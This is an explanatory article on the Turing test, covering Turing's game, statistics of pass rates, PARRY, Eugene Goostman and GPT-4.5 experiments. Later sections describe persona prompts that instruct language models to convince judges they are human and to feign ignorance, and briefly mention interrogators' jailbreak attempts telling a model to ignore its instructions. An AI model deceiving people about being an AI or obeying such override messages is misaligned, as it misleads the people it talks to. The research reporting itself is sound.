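# The Turing test and the imitation of particular people as measures of AI

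## Turing's imitation game and how a test is scored

In the Turing test, a judge converses by text and must tell a machine from a human. Alan Turing, the British mathematician and computing pioneer, described it in 1950 as the imitation game and offered it as a replacement for the question of whether machines can think. In the familiar form, the machine can pass as any human. Later versions are more specific about whom the machine imitates. Programmers have written programs that pose as a psychiatric patient or a teenage boy, and researchers have set computer systems to imitate a historical figure, or a living person in conversation with that person's friends.

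When a judge takes a machine for a person, or for a particular person, what that shows depends largely on who judged, for how long, and against what standard. The judge is called the interrogator, and the target is the person, or kind of person, that the machine has to pass for. The pass rate is the share of games in which the interrogator takes the machine for the human, or for the person it imitates.

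### The game of 1950

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, starts with a game for three people and no machine. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from an interrogator (C), who may be of either sex. They communicate by teleprinter so that the interrogator can't hear their voices. The interrogator, who knows the two players only as X and Y, asks them questions and then has to say which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to make the interrogator answer wrongly, and he may lie. In Turing's example, he claims to have shingled hair, with the longest strands about nine inches long. The woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing thought her best strategy was probably to answer truthfully, though he recognized that insisting "I am the woman" would not help, because the man can type the same thing.

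A machine then takes the man's place. Turing asks whether the interrogator will now "decide wrongly as often" as in the games between a man and a woman. This comparison is his criterion, so the test needs both sets of games. If men fool the interrogator in 40 games out of 100, a machine does well when it fools the interrogator in about 40 out of 100. The philosopher Jack Copeland, who introduced the paper for the 2004 collection *The Essential Turing*, argues that the man-woman game is part of the scoring. He is disagreeing with Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges, who had dismissed that game as a red herring. Copeland also points out that Turing offered a criterion of thinking but declined to define it, so a machine might think and still fail because it seemed very unlike a person in conversation.

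The original game already had a narrow target, because the man has to pass for a woman and seeming human does not help him. Commentators disagree about whether the machine must pass for a woman too. Several have read Turing's paper that way, but Copeland thinks it unlikely, since Turing later in the same paper gives the part of B to a man, and in a 1952 radio discussion he spoke of the machine pretending to be a man. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) argues that the puzzle comes from reading Turing's paper too rigidly. On this account, Turing varied the design on purpose, and any type of player can be narrowed to a more specific one, such as from women to women with a certain property. If the narrowing continues, the type eventually includes only one person.

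Turing argued that a digital computer with enough storage and speed could mimic any particular machine that moves between a finite number of definite states, and that no interrogator could tell the copy from the original. Someone would have to program the computer afresh for each machine it was to mimic. Success is guaranteed only if the programmer has a complete table of the original's behaviour, and nobody has such a table for a human being.

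### The prediction about the year 2000

Many accounts of the test instead use a standard taken from a forecast Turing made. He believed that by about the year 2000 computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. This forecast does not define what a machine must do to count as thinking, and *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) is among the papers that distinguish the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* separates the empirical question of whether machines have reached the 70% level from the conceptual question of whether reaching it would give anyone reason to credit them with thought.

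Turing's forecast was also more modest than it sounds. According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, he said on BBC radio in 1952 that it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. The two statements are compatible, because fooling three average people in ten after five minutes is much easier than withstanding unlimited questioning.

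Experimenters have seldom run both of the games that Turing's criterion calls for. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) reports 37 games of each kind, played at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand with no time limit and no participant in more than one game. Interrogators told the man from the woman in 16 of 37 games (43%), no better than chance, and the machine from the human in 36 of 37. The machine was GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model that was already old when the results appeared, so the machine-human result is weak evidence about current systems. The man-woman result is more useful because it suggests that Turing's criterion and the simpler 50% standard may be nearly the same in practice, though with so few games the true rate could be between 28% and 59%.

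### What every version has to settle

In the two-party test, the interrogator talks to one hidden partner and says whether it is a human or a machine. In the three-party test, the interrogator talks to a human and a machine and must pick the human. Turing's 1950 paper describes the three-party test, but he used both designs. *Rethinking Turing's Test and the Philosophical Implications* (Proudfoot, 2020) traces the idea to 1948, when Turing described a chess player who faces either a weak human player or a "paper machine", a person following written rules by hand. In the radio discussion *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), a jury replaces the single interrogator and judges several times, sometimes facing a real man instead of a machine.

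Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, give reasons to think the three-party test is harder for the machine. The interrogator can compare the machine and the human directly, whereas in the two-party test the interrogator can only compare one witness with a mental picture of how people talk. The interrogator also knows that exactly one of the two witnesses is a machine, so they cannot make the mistake of judging both to be human.

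The length of a game matters, though it is less clear how much. The usual five-minute limit comes from Turing's forecast, but he set no time limit in his criterion for passing. The interrogators in New Zealand, who could take as long as they liked, spent an average of 14 minutes on games with the machine and 24 on games with the man and the woman. Temtsin and colleagues suspect that short games explain some of the passes that others reported. Their own data do not settle the question, because the length of a game had no significant effect on whether the verdict was right.

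Turing wanted an "average" interrogator, and in 1952 he ruled out experts on machines. Proudfoot considers this essential to his idea, because she reads the game as a test of how an ordinary person responds to the machine, and only indirectly of the machine's behaviour. Whether or not she is right about Turing, two things are indistinguishable only to some judge, as *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) makes explicit in its definitions. An interrogator may fail to tell the two apart because of the interrogator's own limits, a possibility that *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) tries to isolate by experiment.

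A judge's knowledge can help as much as skill. Students questioning a supposed fellow student, unlike strangers on the internet, can ask about lunch spots on campus. The instructions to the human witness also matter, though reports of a test often omit them. In Turing's game, the woman tries to help the interrogator. Jones and Bergen similarly told their human witnesses to convince the interrogator that they were human. But in "Human or Not?", an online game with about 1.5 million players, people could pretend to be chatbots for fun. Each witness who does this makes the interrogator's verdicts less reliable without any improvement in the machine.

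What an interrogator can check depends on who is being imitated. If the target is an anonymous stranger, the interrogator can only judge whether the answers are the sort that people give. A friend of the target can draw on shared memories and a known way of writing, as in the games of Wellyanto and colleagues. A historical figure can't take part in the test, so the machine's answers must be compared with surviving documents or with the answers of a human imitating the same figure.

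### Counting the verdicts

In a three-party test, an interrogator who guesses will be right 50% of the time. The pass rate and the rate of correct identification add up to 100%, so either can be the score. In a two-party test, the pass rate alone can mislead, because people may lean towards one answer. In *BEAGLE* (2026), a paper on software that simulates students' work, judges labelled 57% of the artificial records as real, enough to pass if taken alone, but they also labelled 62% of the real records as real. They leaned towards "real" and perhaps had a faint ability to tell the difference.

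Experimenters also disagree about the pass mark. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists three practices: using the 70% forecast as the mark, asking whether the machine does better than chance at convincing the interrogator, and comparing the results with those of the man-woman game. It also notes that Turing never said how many games to play. If interrogators are right 65% of the time over a very large number of games, the machine passes by the 70% rule and fails by the chance rule. By Turing's criterion, the comparison with the man-woman game, the result depends on how well the men did. According to *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025), the 70% mark is easier to meet, and true indistinguishability would mean that interrogators are right 50% of the time.

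Most recent experiments set the pass mark at 50%, the rate expected by chance. Researchers test for a significant difference from chance and, if they find none, report that people could not tell the machine from the human. But when there are few games, failing to find a significant difference is only weak evidence that the true rate is 50%.

An invented example shows how weak. Interrogators play 36 three-party games and pick the human in 18 of them. The identification rate is exactly 50%, as good a result as the machine's builders could hope for short of beating the humans. A 95% interval gives the range of true rates that the data leave reasonably open; the method behind it captures the true rate in about 95 studies out of 100. By Wilson's formula, a standard one for small samples, an even split in $n$ games gives an interval, in percentage points, of

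$$50 \pm \frac{98}{\sqrt{n + 3.84}}$$

If interrogators are right in 18 of 36 games, the 95% confidence interval for their true accuracy is roughly 34% to 66%. They may be guessing, or they may have a modest but real ability to spot the machine, for example a true accuracy of 60%. A study of this size would usually miss that ability. Statistical significance at the conventional level requires 25 correct verdicts out of 36, and interrogators with a true accuracy of 60% get that many only about 16% of the time.

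| Games | Correct verdicts | 95% interval for the identification rate |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 18 | 34.5% to 65.5% |
| 94 | 47 | 40.1% to 59.9% |
| 190 | 95 | 43.0% to 57.0% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 46.9% to 53.1% |

The experimenters need 94 games to exclude a 60% identification rate, even if the verdicts split exactly evenly. When every interrogator is guessing, the share of correct verdicts will often be somewhat above half by chance, so the experimenters should plan for about 190 games to have an 80% chance of getting an interval that ends below 60%. These figures assume that the games are independent. The experimenters generally need more games if one person judges several, as is common.

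For a test in Finland, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) registered in advance a rule that the model would pass if identification accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. Registering the rule prevents anyone from changing it after seeing the results. But under any rule of this form, a smaller study makes a pass more likely, and almost anything passes when there are very few games.

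Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that their interrogators could detect a bad imitation. The interrogators identified the human against ELIZA far more often than chance, so they were not all guessing throughout, though they could still have missed a subtler difference. A machine can also be judged human significantly more than 50% of the time, as GPT-4.5 was in their experiment, and then the argument no longer depends on a failure to find a difference.

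The most direct remedy is an equivalence test. The experimenters choose a margin within which a difference is too small to matter, then test whether the true value is above the lower edge and whether it is below the upper one. Both tests must succeed. In *BEAGLE*, 71 participants made 852 judgments and got 450 right, or 52.8%, with a p-value of 0.053. One more correct judgment would have brought the p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the lack of significance was weak evidence that people could not tell artificial records from real ones. *BEAGLE* also measured discriminability, a score that is zero when people cannot tell the two apart and that corrects for any lean towards one answer. The score was 0.15, against a margin of 0.3 either way, and both tests succeeded, the closer one with a p-value of 0.038. For a judge with no lean, a discriminability of 0.3 means being right about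 56% of the time. Any ability to spot the artificial records was therefore probably smaller than that, which is more useful to know than that they passed. A stricter reader could still ask for a narrower margin, or object that each participant supplied twelve of the judgments.

No number of games can establish full equality between an imitator and the original. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* defines a stronger relation, in which the imitator's answers have nearly the same statistical distribution as the original's in every possible context, but says there is no good way to test it because there may be infinitely many contexts. A finite test includes only the questions its interrogators thought to ask.

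### Language models and persona prompts

Nearly all the machines in recent tests are large language models. A language model is a neural network that developers train on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, and then usually adjust with feedback on its answers. It produces a reply piece by piece, each piece depending on the text so far. That text includes the conversation with the interrogator and a prompt that the experimenters write and the interrogator never sees.

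A persona prompt is written instructions that give the model a character and a manner of speaking. The one in Jones and Bergen's experiment describes a somewhat nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games and internet culture, knows little about the world and does not pretend otherwise. It calls for replies mostly under five words, with some slang and no full stop at the end. The prompt does not change the network, only which of its learned ways of writing the model uses. A pass rate depends on the prompt as well as the model. Interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games with the persona prompt, and in 36% with a plainer one that gave it the same goal and background information but no character.

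The aim of the machine's builders also matters. Turing granted that the machine's best strategy might not be to imitate a man, but he thought any such effect would be small and assumed that the machine should give the answers a man would naturally give. A machine that follows this assumption is a faithful imitator, a system built to do what the target would do in the same situation. A pass-seeking imitator is a system built to make the judge say that it is the target, by any means that works. In a few minutes of small talk with a stranger, both might type the same replies. They behave differently when acting like the target would make the judge decide against the machine, or when a trick the target wouldn't use would convince the judge. The persona prompt for GPT-4.5 had elements of both approaches, since it gave the model the goal of convincing the interrogator but also described a teenager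 who does not try very hard to convince anyone.

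## PARRY and Eugene Goostman, two programs with a narrow character

Programmers gave their programs characters long before persona prompts existed. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA in 1966, and in its best-known script it plays a psychotherapist. ELIZA looks for a keyword in what the user types and uses a rule attached to that keyword to turn the user's own words into a reply. If the user types "I am worried about my brother", a rule for "I am" can produce "How long have you been worried about your brother?" When it finds no keyword, it replies with something like "Please go on". The program has no information about brothers or worry, but the role hides this because a therapist can reasonably say little and keep the patient talking.

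Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford University, had his program play the patient, which is a harder part because the patient has to answer questions. He chose a patient with paranoia for scientific reasons, but the paranoia also made the part much easier to play.

### How PARRY chose its replies

In *Artificial Paranoia*, Colby, Weber and Hilf (1971) wanted a theory of paranoia explicit enough to run as a program. On their account, a paranoid person searches what other people say for signs of malice and may find them where nobody intended any. Their program, later known as PARRY, does the same with an interviewer's typed sentences. It plays a single 28-year-old post office clerk who bets on horses. He once beat up a bookmaker who had not paid him, and later realized that the bookmaker might have friends in the underworld. He is eager to tell this story to someone he can trust, so he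 drops hints and watches how the interviewer reacts.

PARRY scans each sentence in a fixed order. It looks first for a suggestion that the patient is mentally ill, then for the Mafia and related words, then for subjects he is touchy about, such as his looks or his family. After that it looks for words like "police" or "bets", which connect to the underworld less directly. What it finds changes three numbers, for fear, anger and mistrust, on a scale from 0 to 20. Physical threats raise fear and insults raise anger, by the rule

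$$V_{\text{new}} = V_{\text{old}} + r\,(20 - V_{\text{old}})$$

where $V$ is the level of fear or anger and $r$ is a fraction that depends on the remark. Suppose $r$ is 0.3. An insult then takes anger from 0 to 6, but adds only 3 points if anger already stands at 10. After each exchange anger falls by 1 point and fear by 0.3, so a 6-point rise in anger wears off in six harmless exchanges, while the same rise in fear takes twenty. Mistrust goes up whenever fear or anger does and falls by only 0.05 at a time. Its minimum also rises, so an interviewer who has once alarmed the patient can't fully win him back.

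These levels determine what kind of reply PARRY gives. When fear is high, it avoids the question and asks about the interviewer's motives, and when fear is extreme, it ends the interview. When anger is high and fear is not, it attacks. It tries to give a reasonable answer only when both are fairly low. A compliment calms the patient if mistrust is low and angers him if mistrust is high. Colby's team wrote most of the replies in advance, and PARRY selects from them. In one demonstration, the interviewer suggested that the patient was paranoid about the Mafia. Within two exchanges, PARRY accused him of planning to give it electric shocks and said goodbye.

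PARRY's great weakness was understanding English. It worked from key words and often could not interpret a question at all. If the conversation was already heading towards gangsters, it then moved on to its next prepared remark about them. Otherwise it gave an uninformative reply or said that it did not understand. Colby and colleagues acknowledged that simulating paranoia made this weakness less noticeable. A patient with a one-track mind may well ignore a question and return to his obsession, so the program's failure to understand would usually look like the rigidity typical of paranoia.

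### How psychiatrists explained the odd answers

In *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation*, Colby, Hilf and colleagues (1971) had eight psychiatrists conduct interviews by teletype. Each interviewed PARRY and a hospital patient diagnosed with paranoia, without knowing that either might be a program. The psychiatrists rated every reply for paranoia from 0 to 9 and explained their ratings aloud on tape.

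One psychiatrist asked whether the patient had been actively trying to avoid the underworld. PARRY replied that no one has any power over gangsters. The psychiatrist noticed that this did not follow from the question, and suggested that the patient might have become too defensive to answer directly. He rated the reply only 2 out of 9, but left his overall rating of the patient at 9. PARRY uses the same sentence in a demonstration interview in *Artificial Paranoia*. In that case it could not interpret the question, so it gave the next line in a sequence leading to the topic of the Mafia. Very probably the same thing happened in the psychiatrist's interview.

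Other evasions helped PARRY. When the psychiatrist asked why the patient had brought up the underworld, PARRY asked what information he had on it. The psychiatrist called this "evasiveness about my evasiveness", said that in his experience it was common with paranoia, and gave the reply a 6. Failing to answer a question would normally count against a machine, but this psychiatrist had a clinical explanation for it.

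Of the first 25 psychiatrists to interview PARRY, 23 judged it paranoid and two thought it brain-damaged because of its trouble with language. In the eight formal interviews, Sylvia Weber, one of PARRY's programmers, corrected misspellings in the psychiatrists' messages before the program received them, but she did not change its replies.

### Picking the machine from a transcript

The psychiatrists in those interviews were diagnosing patients. In *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients ...*, Colby and Hilf (1972) tested whether experts could identify the machine. They mailed pairs of transcripts to 100 psychiatrists, explained that one interview was with a patient and the other with a computer model, and asked which was which. Because psychiatrists might be familiar with patients but not with programs, Colby and Hilf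 then sent the same pairs to 100 members of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists.

Both groups did about as well as chance. In Colby's papers, 48% is the computer scientists' score, though later accounts often attribute it to the psychiatrists. The table also includes a third experiment, which used a deliberately bad version of PARRY. The intervals are calculated with Wilson's formula.

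| Judges | Program in the transcripts | Replies | Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrists | PARRY | 41 | 21 (51%) | 36% to 66% |
| Computer scientists | PARRY | 67 | 32 (48%) | 36% to 60% |
| Psychiatrists | Random version of PARRY | 69 | 34 (49%) | 38% to 61% |

None of these judges could ask questions. They read interviews by psychiatrists who had no reason to try to expose a machine. Colby's team arranged it that way because they had learned that an interviewer who knows about the program starts asking questions meant to catch it instead of questions that bear on paranoia. This arrangement is sensible for studying paranoia, but it removes most of the difficulty of Turing's game. Colby and Hilf thought that in an ideal test the judges would conduct the interviews themselves, and they said their 1971 model would fail such a test.

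The random version produced the more damaging result. Colby and Hilf (1973), in *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes*, kept PARRY's stock of sentences but had the program choose among them at random, whatever the interviewer typed. This removed the mechanisms for fear, anger and mistrust, yet psychiatrists still could not tell the patient from the program in the transcripts. Colby concluded in *Validation* (1974), a draft chapter for his book on PARRY, that when a poor model passes a test, the test is probably weak.

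The same psychiatrists could tell the difference when asked a more specific question. *Ten Criticisms of PARRY* (Colby, 1974) reports that, on a 0 to 9 scale for disordered thinking, the random version averaged 5.94 and the patients 2.99, while ordinary PARRY had averaged 3.78. Colby used this to answer the complaint that PARRY's performance came entirely from its canned sentences and not from the theory. His answer is fair but limited, because PARRY's method of choosing replies made it more coherent but made no detectable difference to how often judges picked the wrong transcript.

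Colby and Hilf also collected detailed ratings through a further mailing to 400 psychiatrists. PARRY scored higher than real patients for anger, mistrust and suspiciousness, but about half as high for delusions (1.51 against 3.06). A program can easily seem suspicious, because it can question the interviewer's motives without understanding much of what the interviewer typed. Seeming delusional is harder, because the program has to keep a false story going and answer questions about it.

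Even the ratings for paranoia, on which Colby's team based their first claim of success, look less favourable when separated by version of the program. PARRY came in a strong version, with delusions about the Mafia, and a weak version that was merely suspicious. Among the eight interviewers and 33 other psychiatrists who rated transcripts, 35 gave PARRY and the patient different overall scores, and 15 of those 35 rated PARRY the more paranoid. Colby's team took a figure so near to half as support for the simulation. But the strong version was rated more paranoid than the patient in 11 of 13 comparisons, and the weak version in only 4 of 22, so the near-even total averages one version that was too paranoid with another that was not paranoid enough. Colby's team did report this contrast, correctly, as evidence that turning up the settings had the intended effect. The comparison also relied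 on very few patients. One man supplied four of the human interviews according to the 1971 report, and six according to the 1974 chapter.

Colby wrote that PARRY was reasonably good at acting paranoid and acting like a patient, but failed to act like a person because it had too little knowledge. He also thought that asking judges to identify the machine was not a stringent test, since people would accept almost anything typed over a teletype as human.

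### Eugene Goostman at the Royal Society

Chatbot contests had become a regular event by the time of the next famous claim. Hugh Loebner, an American inventor and businessman, launched an annual contest in 1990 in which judges typed to programs and people and tried to tell them apart. Each year's prize went to the program the judges found most human-like, so a program only had to beat the other chatbots to win. The contest ran for about three decades, and no program passed the full test. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, called it a publicity stunt.

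Eugene Goostman came second there in 2005 and again in 2008. Vladimir Veselov, Eugene Demchenko and Sergey Ulasen began developing the program in St Petersburg in 2001. It posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odesa, Ukraine, who was writing in a foreign language and could not be expected to know much. At a large contest in 2012, it convinced 29% of the judges that it was human.

On 7 June 2014, the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death, the University of Reading ran another contest at the Royal Society in London. The Conversation's *A computer beating humans and passing Turing's test wasn't a fair fight* lists 30 judges, five programs and 25 humans. The chats lasted five minutes, and Eugene convinced 10 of the 30 judges (33%) that it was human. The next day the organisers announced in the university's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) that a program had passed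 the Turing test "for the very first time".

The organisers based the 30% pass mark on Turing's 70% forecast, not on his criterion, which was a comparison with a game between two humans. Eugene convinced ten of 30 judges. With one fewer, its rate would have been exactly 30%, and with two fewer it would have failed. The 95% interval for its rate is roughly 19% to 51%, so the result doesn't show that Eugene would reach 30% with a larger number of similar judges. The 2012 result was one percentage point below the mark and hardly different from the 2014 one, but it isn't remembered as a milestone.

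Critics immediately disputed the claim. They included Murray Shanahan, a professor of computing at Imperial College London, according to the college's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*. Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014) contains the objection most relevant here, that playing a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy was a way of masking odd responses. A judge could attribute ungrammatical replies or gaps in Eugene's knowledge to his English or his age.

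Kevin Warwick, a visiting professor at Reading who organised the event, anticipated a different objection, that other programs had passed before. In a press release statement quoted in Zeus News' *What OS offers Eugene?*, he replied that this event had more simultaneous comparisons than any earlier one, that it was independently verified, and that the conversations were unrestricted. A true Turing test, he said, does not fix the questions or topics in advance.

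The last point has some merit, since a contest that limits each program to one subject is much easier. But Eugene's character had a similar effect without such a rule. Judges could ask about anything, and on most subjects a 13-year-old boy with limited English could fail to give a good answer without seeming less human.

### Why an undemanding target lowers the standard

A bad answer helps the interrogator identify the machine only if the machine is more likely to give it than the target is. In an invented example, a weak program dodges half of the questions put to it, and an ordinary adult dodges one in twenty. Each dodge is then ten times as likely from the program, so two or three should be enough to identify it. If the target is instead a guarded patient who dodges four questions in ten, each dodge is only 1.25 times as likely from the program, and even five in a row only about triple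 the odds that the respondent is the machine (treating the dodges as independent). The program is equally weak in both cases, but the interrogator learns much less from its failures when the target is the patient.

PARRY's evasions were a fair part of the imitation, because some paranoid patients are evasive and a program that answered every question frankly would imitate them poorly. Paranoid patients are also the right comparison for a claim that a program resembles a paranoid patient on a teletype. But that resemblance does not support a claim about machines and people in general. Colby mostly avoided this mistake, but the organisers of the 2014 Goostman test made it.

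A narrow character is not always easy to imitate. A program that had to pass for a working chemist would face a harder test than one that could be anybody, provided that the interrogator knew some chemistry. PARRY and Eugene both played characters who could be ignorant or miss the point without surprising anyone. GPT-4.5 had some of the same protection in Jones and Bergen's study, where it played a 19-year-old who knows little about the world, though it is vastly more capable than either program.

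Pass rates for different targets therefore can't be compared directly. Psychiatrists mistook PARRY for the patient 49% of the time, and judges took Eugene for a boy 33% of the time. Comparing these rates directly would suggest that chatbots got worse over forty years. The random version of PARRY scored 51%, above the 36% that GPT-4.5 scored with no character to play. Test design explains part of these differences, because some judges read transcripts and others asked questions, but the different targets would distort the comparison even if the designs were identical.

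Eugene's score should be compared with that of a real 13-year-old from Odesa typing in English to the same judges. Turing asked for a similar comparison, with a man pretending to be a woman in place of the boy. Colby's random program provides a second baseline, because it measures how convincing a character can be with almost nothing behind it. A version of Eugene that picked its lines at random would have shown how many of those ten judges the character alone could convince.

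## GPT-4.5 in the three-party test

Nobody could tell how many of Eugene Goostman's ten votes were due to its character. In experiments at the University of California San Diego, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen could measure this effect for language models because they gave the same model a character in some games and none in others. Their main results first appeared in March 2025. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) adds a longer replication with a newer model.

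Jones and Bergen first used the two-party test. For *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), they recruited 500 people through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Each person played one five-minute game. Interrogators took OpenAI's GPT-4 for a human in 54% of games, its predecessor GPT-3.5 in 50% and ELIZA in 22%. By the 50% rule, GPT-4 passed. But interrogators called the real humans human in 67% of games, significantly more often than GPT-4, so as a group they could tell some difference, despite the paper's title. A three-party test avoids this problem because the interrogator has to choose between the human and the machine.

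### The five-minute games

Jones and Bergen registered their hypotheses in advance and ran the three-party test twice, first with 126 psychology undergraduates (average age 21) and then with 158 Prolific workers (average age 39). Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with both witnesses at once on a split screen that looked like an ordinary messaging app, in messages of up to 300 characters. The software delayed the machine's replies according to the length of the messages, so that its speed would not give it away. After five minutes at most, the interrogator chose which witness they thought was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. Participants did not learn during the session whether their verdicts were right. A typical conversation had eight messages, roughly four from each side.

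The test focused on GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, each with and without the persona prompt. The plainer prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator it was human. It also included the rules of the game, recent news, and facts that the human witnesses would know, such as the pay on Prolific or the current psychology courses. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, used only the plainer prompt, and ELIZA served as a deliberately weak opponent.

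| Machine | Pass rate, undergraduates | Pass rate, Prolific workers | Pass rate, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real human in 185 of 254 games, a rate of 73% (95% interval about 67% to 78%). Each interrogator met this version at most once, so the figure does not depend on a few gullible people judging it repeatedly. The rate was significantly above 50% in both groups.

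LLaMa's pass is much less secure. Prolific workers chose it more often than the human, but undergraduates chose it in only 49 of 108 games. This met the registered criterion because it is not significantly below half. However, the data are also consistent with a true rate as low as 36%, which would mean that undergraduates correctly identified the human nearly two-thirds of the time.

### How the persona helped

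The persona doubled GPT-4.5's pass rate and raised LLaMa's from 38% to 56%. Jones and Bergen developed it through repeated testing. For the 2024 test, they used the most successful prompt from an earlier study, in which they had read transcripts and verdicts and revised the wording. Before the three-party test, they tried five prompts and seven models and kept the combinations that did best. This selection didn't inflate the 73%, because that figure comes from new games. But the figure applies to a carefully selected pairing of model and prompt, and a model with an average prompt would probably do worse.

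The character serves largely to hide the model's abilities. Companies train language models to be helpful assistants, so by default the models tend to answer almost anything, politely and in complete sentences, a manner familiar to people who have used a chatbot. The introverted 19-year-old writes a few words of slang and doesn't know very much. In the 2024 prompt, Jones and Bergen also told the model to make spelling mistakes and not to be too knowledgeable, especially about languages and mathematics. Like the boy from Odesa, the character excuses gaps in knowledge, although here the model often has the knowledge and has to conceal it.

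The interrogators' explanations suggest why concealment worked. Their verdicts were among the most accurate when they judged a witness to be human for not knowing something they thought any AI would know. Ignorance was still a fairly good sign of a human, so it was worth imitating. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the models won by making the mistakes a human would make, and that he did not think Turing had this kind of ability in mind.

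An experiment from Ecuador tested ChatGPT-4 without such concealment. Restrepo Echavarria (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, concluded that the model failed because interrogators thought its intellectual abilities exceeded those of individual humans. Giunti (2025), in a reply with the same main title, disputed this verdict, arguing that it relied on rigid criteria and limited data. The objection to the general verdict is reasonable, but the interrogators' reason is still informative because it is nearly the opposite of what exposed older chatbots, which gave themselves away by failing to understand.

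Jones described the test to UC San Diego as "a game about lying for the models", and added that they seem to be really good at it. The description is accurate, since the machine can win only if the interrogator believes something false. The model was also asked to deceive, because even in the plainer prompt its stated goal was to convince the interrogator that it was human. A pass rate therefore measures how well a model deceives when asked to, and is very little evidence of how readily it would deceive otherwise.

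Jones and Bergen think the pass stands even though the models needed so much help from their prompts. They argue that every machine needs instructions, and that ELIZA's rules are just as much the work of a human author. A language model with no prompt would fail trivially, because it would admit to being an AI. They add that developers could train the same manner into the model, so that it would need no prompt. These are good reasons to count the result as a machine's pass, but GPT-4.5 still did not work out how to seem human when told only that it had to. Bergen said that the models had the ability to appear human but perhaps less ability to figure out what that would take.

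### What the interrogators asked

Turing imagined interrogators asking for a sonnet, a sum or a move in chess, but interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of the five-minute games. They made small talk in 61%, asking about the witness's day or job, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or personal experience. In 19% they asked whether the witness was human, which a machine instructed to pass can answer as easily as a person can. A game can count in more than one category.

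Interrogators rarely used the methods associated with the most accurate verdicts. Some typed nonsense or said something bizarre. Others tried a jailbreak, a message meant to make a model drop its instructions, such as an order to ignore everything it had read before. An AI assistant may treat such a message as a request, while a person is more likely to be puzzled or annoyed. Jones and Bergen warn that the methods may not explain the accuracy, because the people who thought of them may have been better interrogators anyway. An experiment that assigned questioning methods at random could separate the two explanations.

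Questions about the weather and human experiences were the least effective at exposing the machine. People have written a great deal about being in love, and the models learned from that writing, so asking what it is like is a weaker test than it seems. In the 2024 test, verdicts were accurate 75% of the time when interrogators asked about human experiences, so such questions may have become less useful within about a year. The comparison is loose, since the earlier test was two-party and used weaker models.

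When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned how a witness wrote (27%) or how the conversation flowed (23%). One noticed a typo, and another noticed that a witness kept avoiding questions. Many reported only a feeling. The most useful clues were a witness's ignorance and how directly the witness dealt with questions, for instance whether they kept asking questions back.

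Knowledge of language models, frequent chatbot use, age and education did not consistently predict accuracy across the two groups. The undergraduates were more accurate than the Prolific workers. They also asked more questions about logic and mathematics, but this probably wasn't the main reason, because they were more accurate with nearly every kind of question. They were talking to fellow students and could draw on shared knowledge of slang and campus life. Even with this advantage, they picked GPT-4.5 over a fellow student as the human in 69% of games.

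### Why ELIZA scored level with GPT-4o

ELIZA and GPT-4o had nearly the same pass rate, 23% and 21%, although GPT-4o, unlike ELIZA, can translate, write working programs and explain a proof. The pass rate is therefore useless for ranking systems by ability.

Each system played about 130 games, so the pass rates are not exact. GPT-4o's true rate could be about eight points higher than ELIZA's or twelve points lower, but either gap would be far smaller than the difference in what the two systems can do. GPT-4.5 without the persona also did not beat ELIZA by a statistically significant margin in either group of interrogators. If the two groups are combined, its lead of about 12 points is probably real, but it is much smaller than the 37 points that the same model gained from a change of prompt.

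The systems failed for different reasons. ELIZA often doesn't address what the interrogator has said, and most interrogators noticed. GPT-4o answered well, but in a manner that many people now associate with AI. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because it did not behave like an AI. One found it sarcastic, and another did not think an AI would be so rude. ELIZA has no sense of humour, but it lacks the fluency and obliging manner that interrogators expected of machines by 2025.

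Jones and Bergen conclude that an interrogator's verdict depends on how they expect both humans and machines to behave. A system can do well by resembling their idea of a human or by differing from their idea of a machine. Pass rates from different decades are hard to compare because people's idea of a machine changes, so a reply that would have exposed a program in 1990 may now count in its favour.

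Similarly, in the 2024 test, GPT-4's pass rate was not significantly higher than GPT-3.5's with the same persona, although GPT-4 was clearly more capable on most tasks. Past a certain level of fluency, more ability seems to help little when a witness is pretending to be an uninformed teenager.

A pass rate is still some evidence of ability. ELIZA can't follow instructions about a character, so no persona prompt could have raised its score. A machine has to use language well enough to stay in character for a few minutes, as GPT-4.5 and LLaMa both could. But above that minimum, a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a more capable system.

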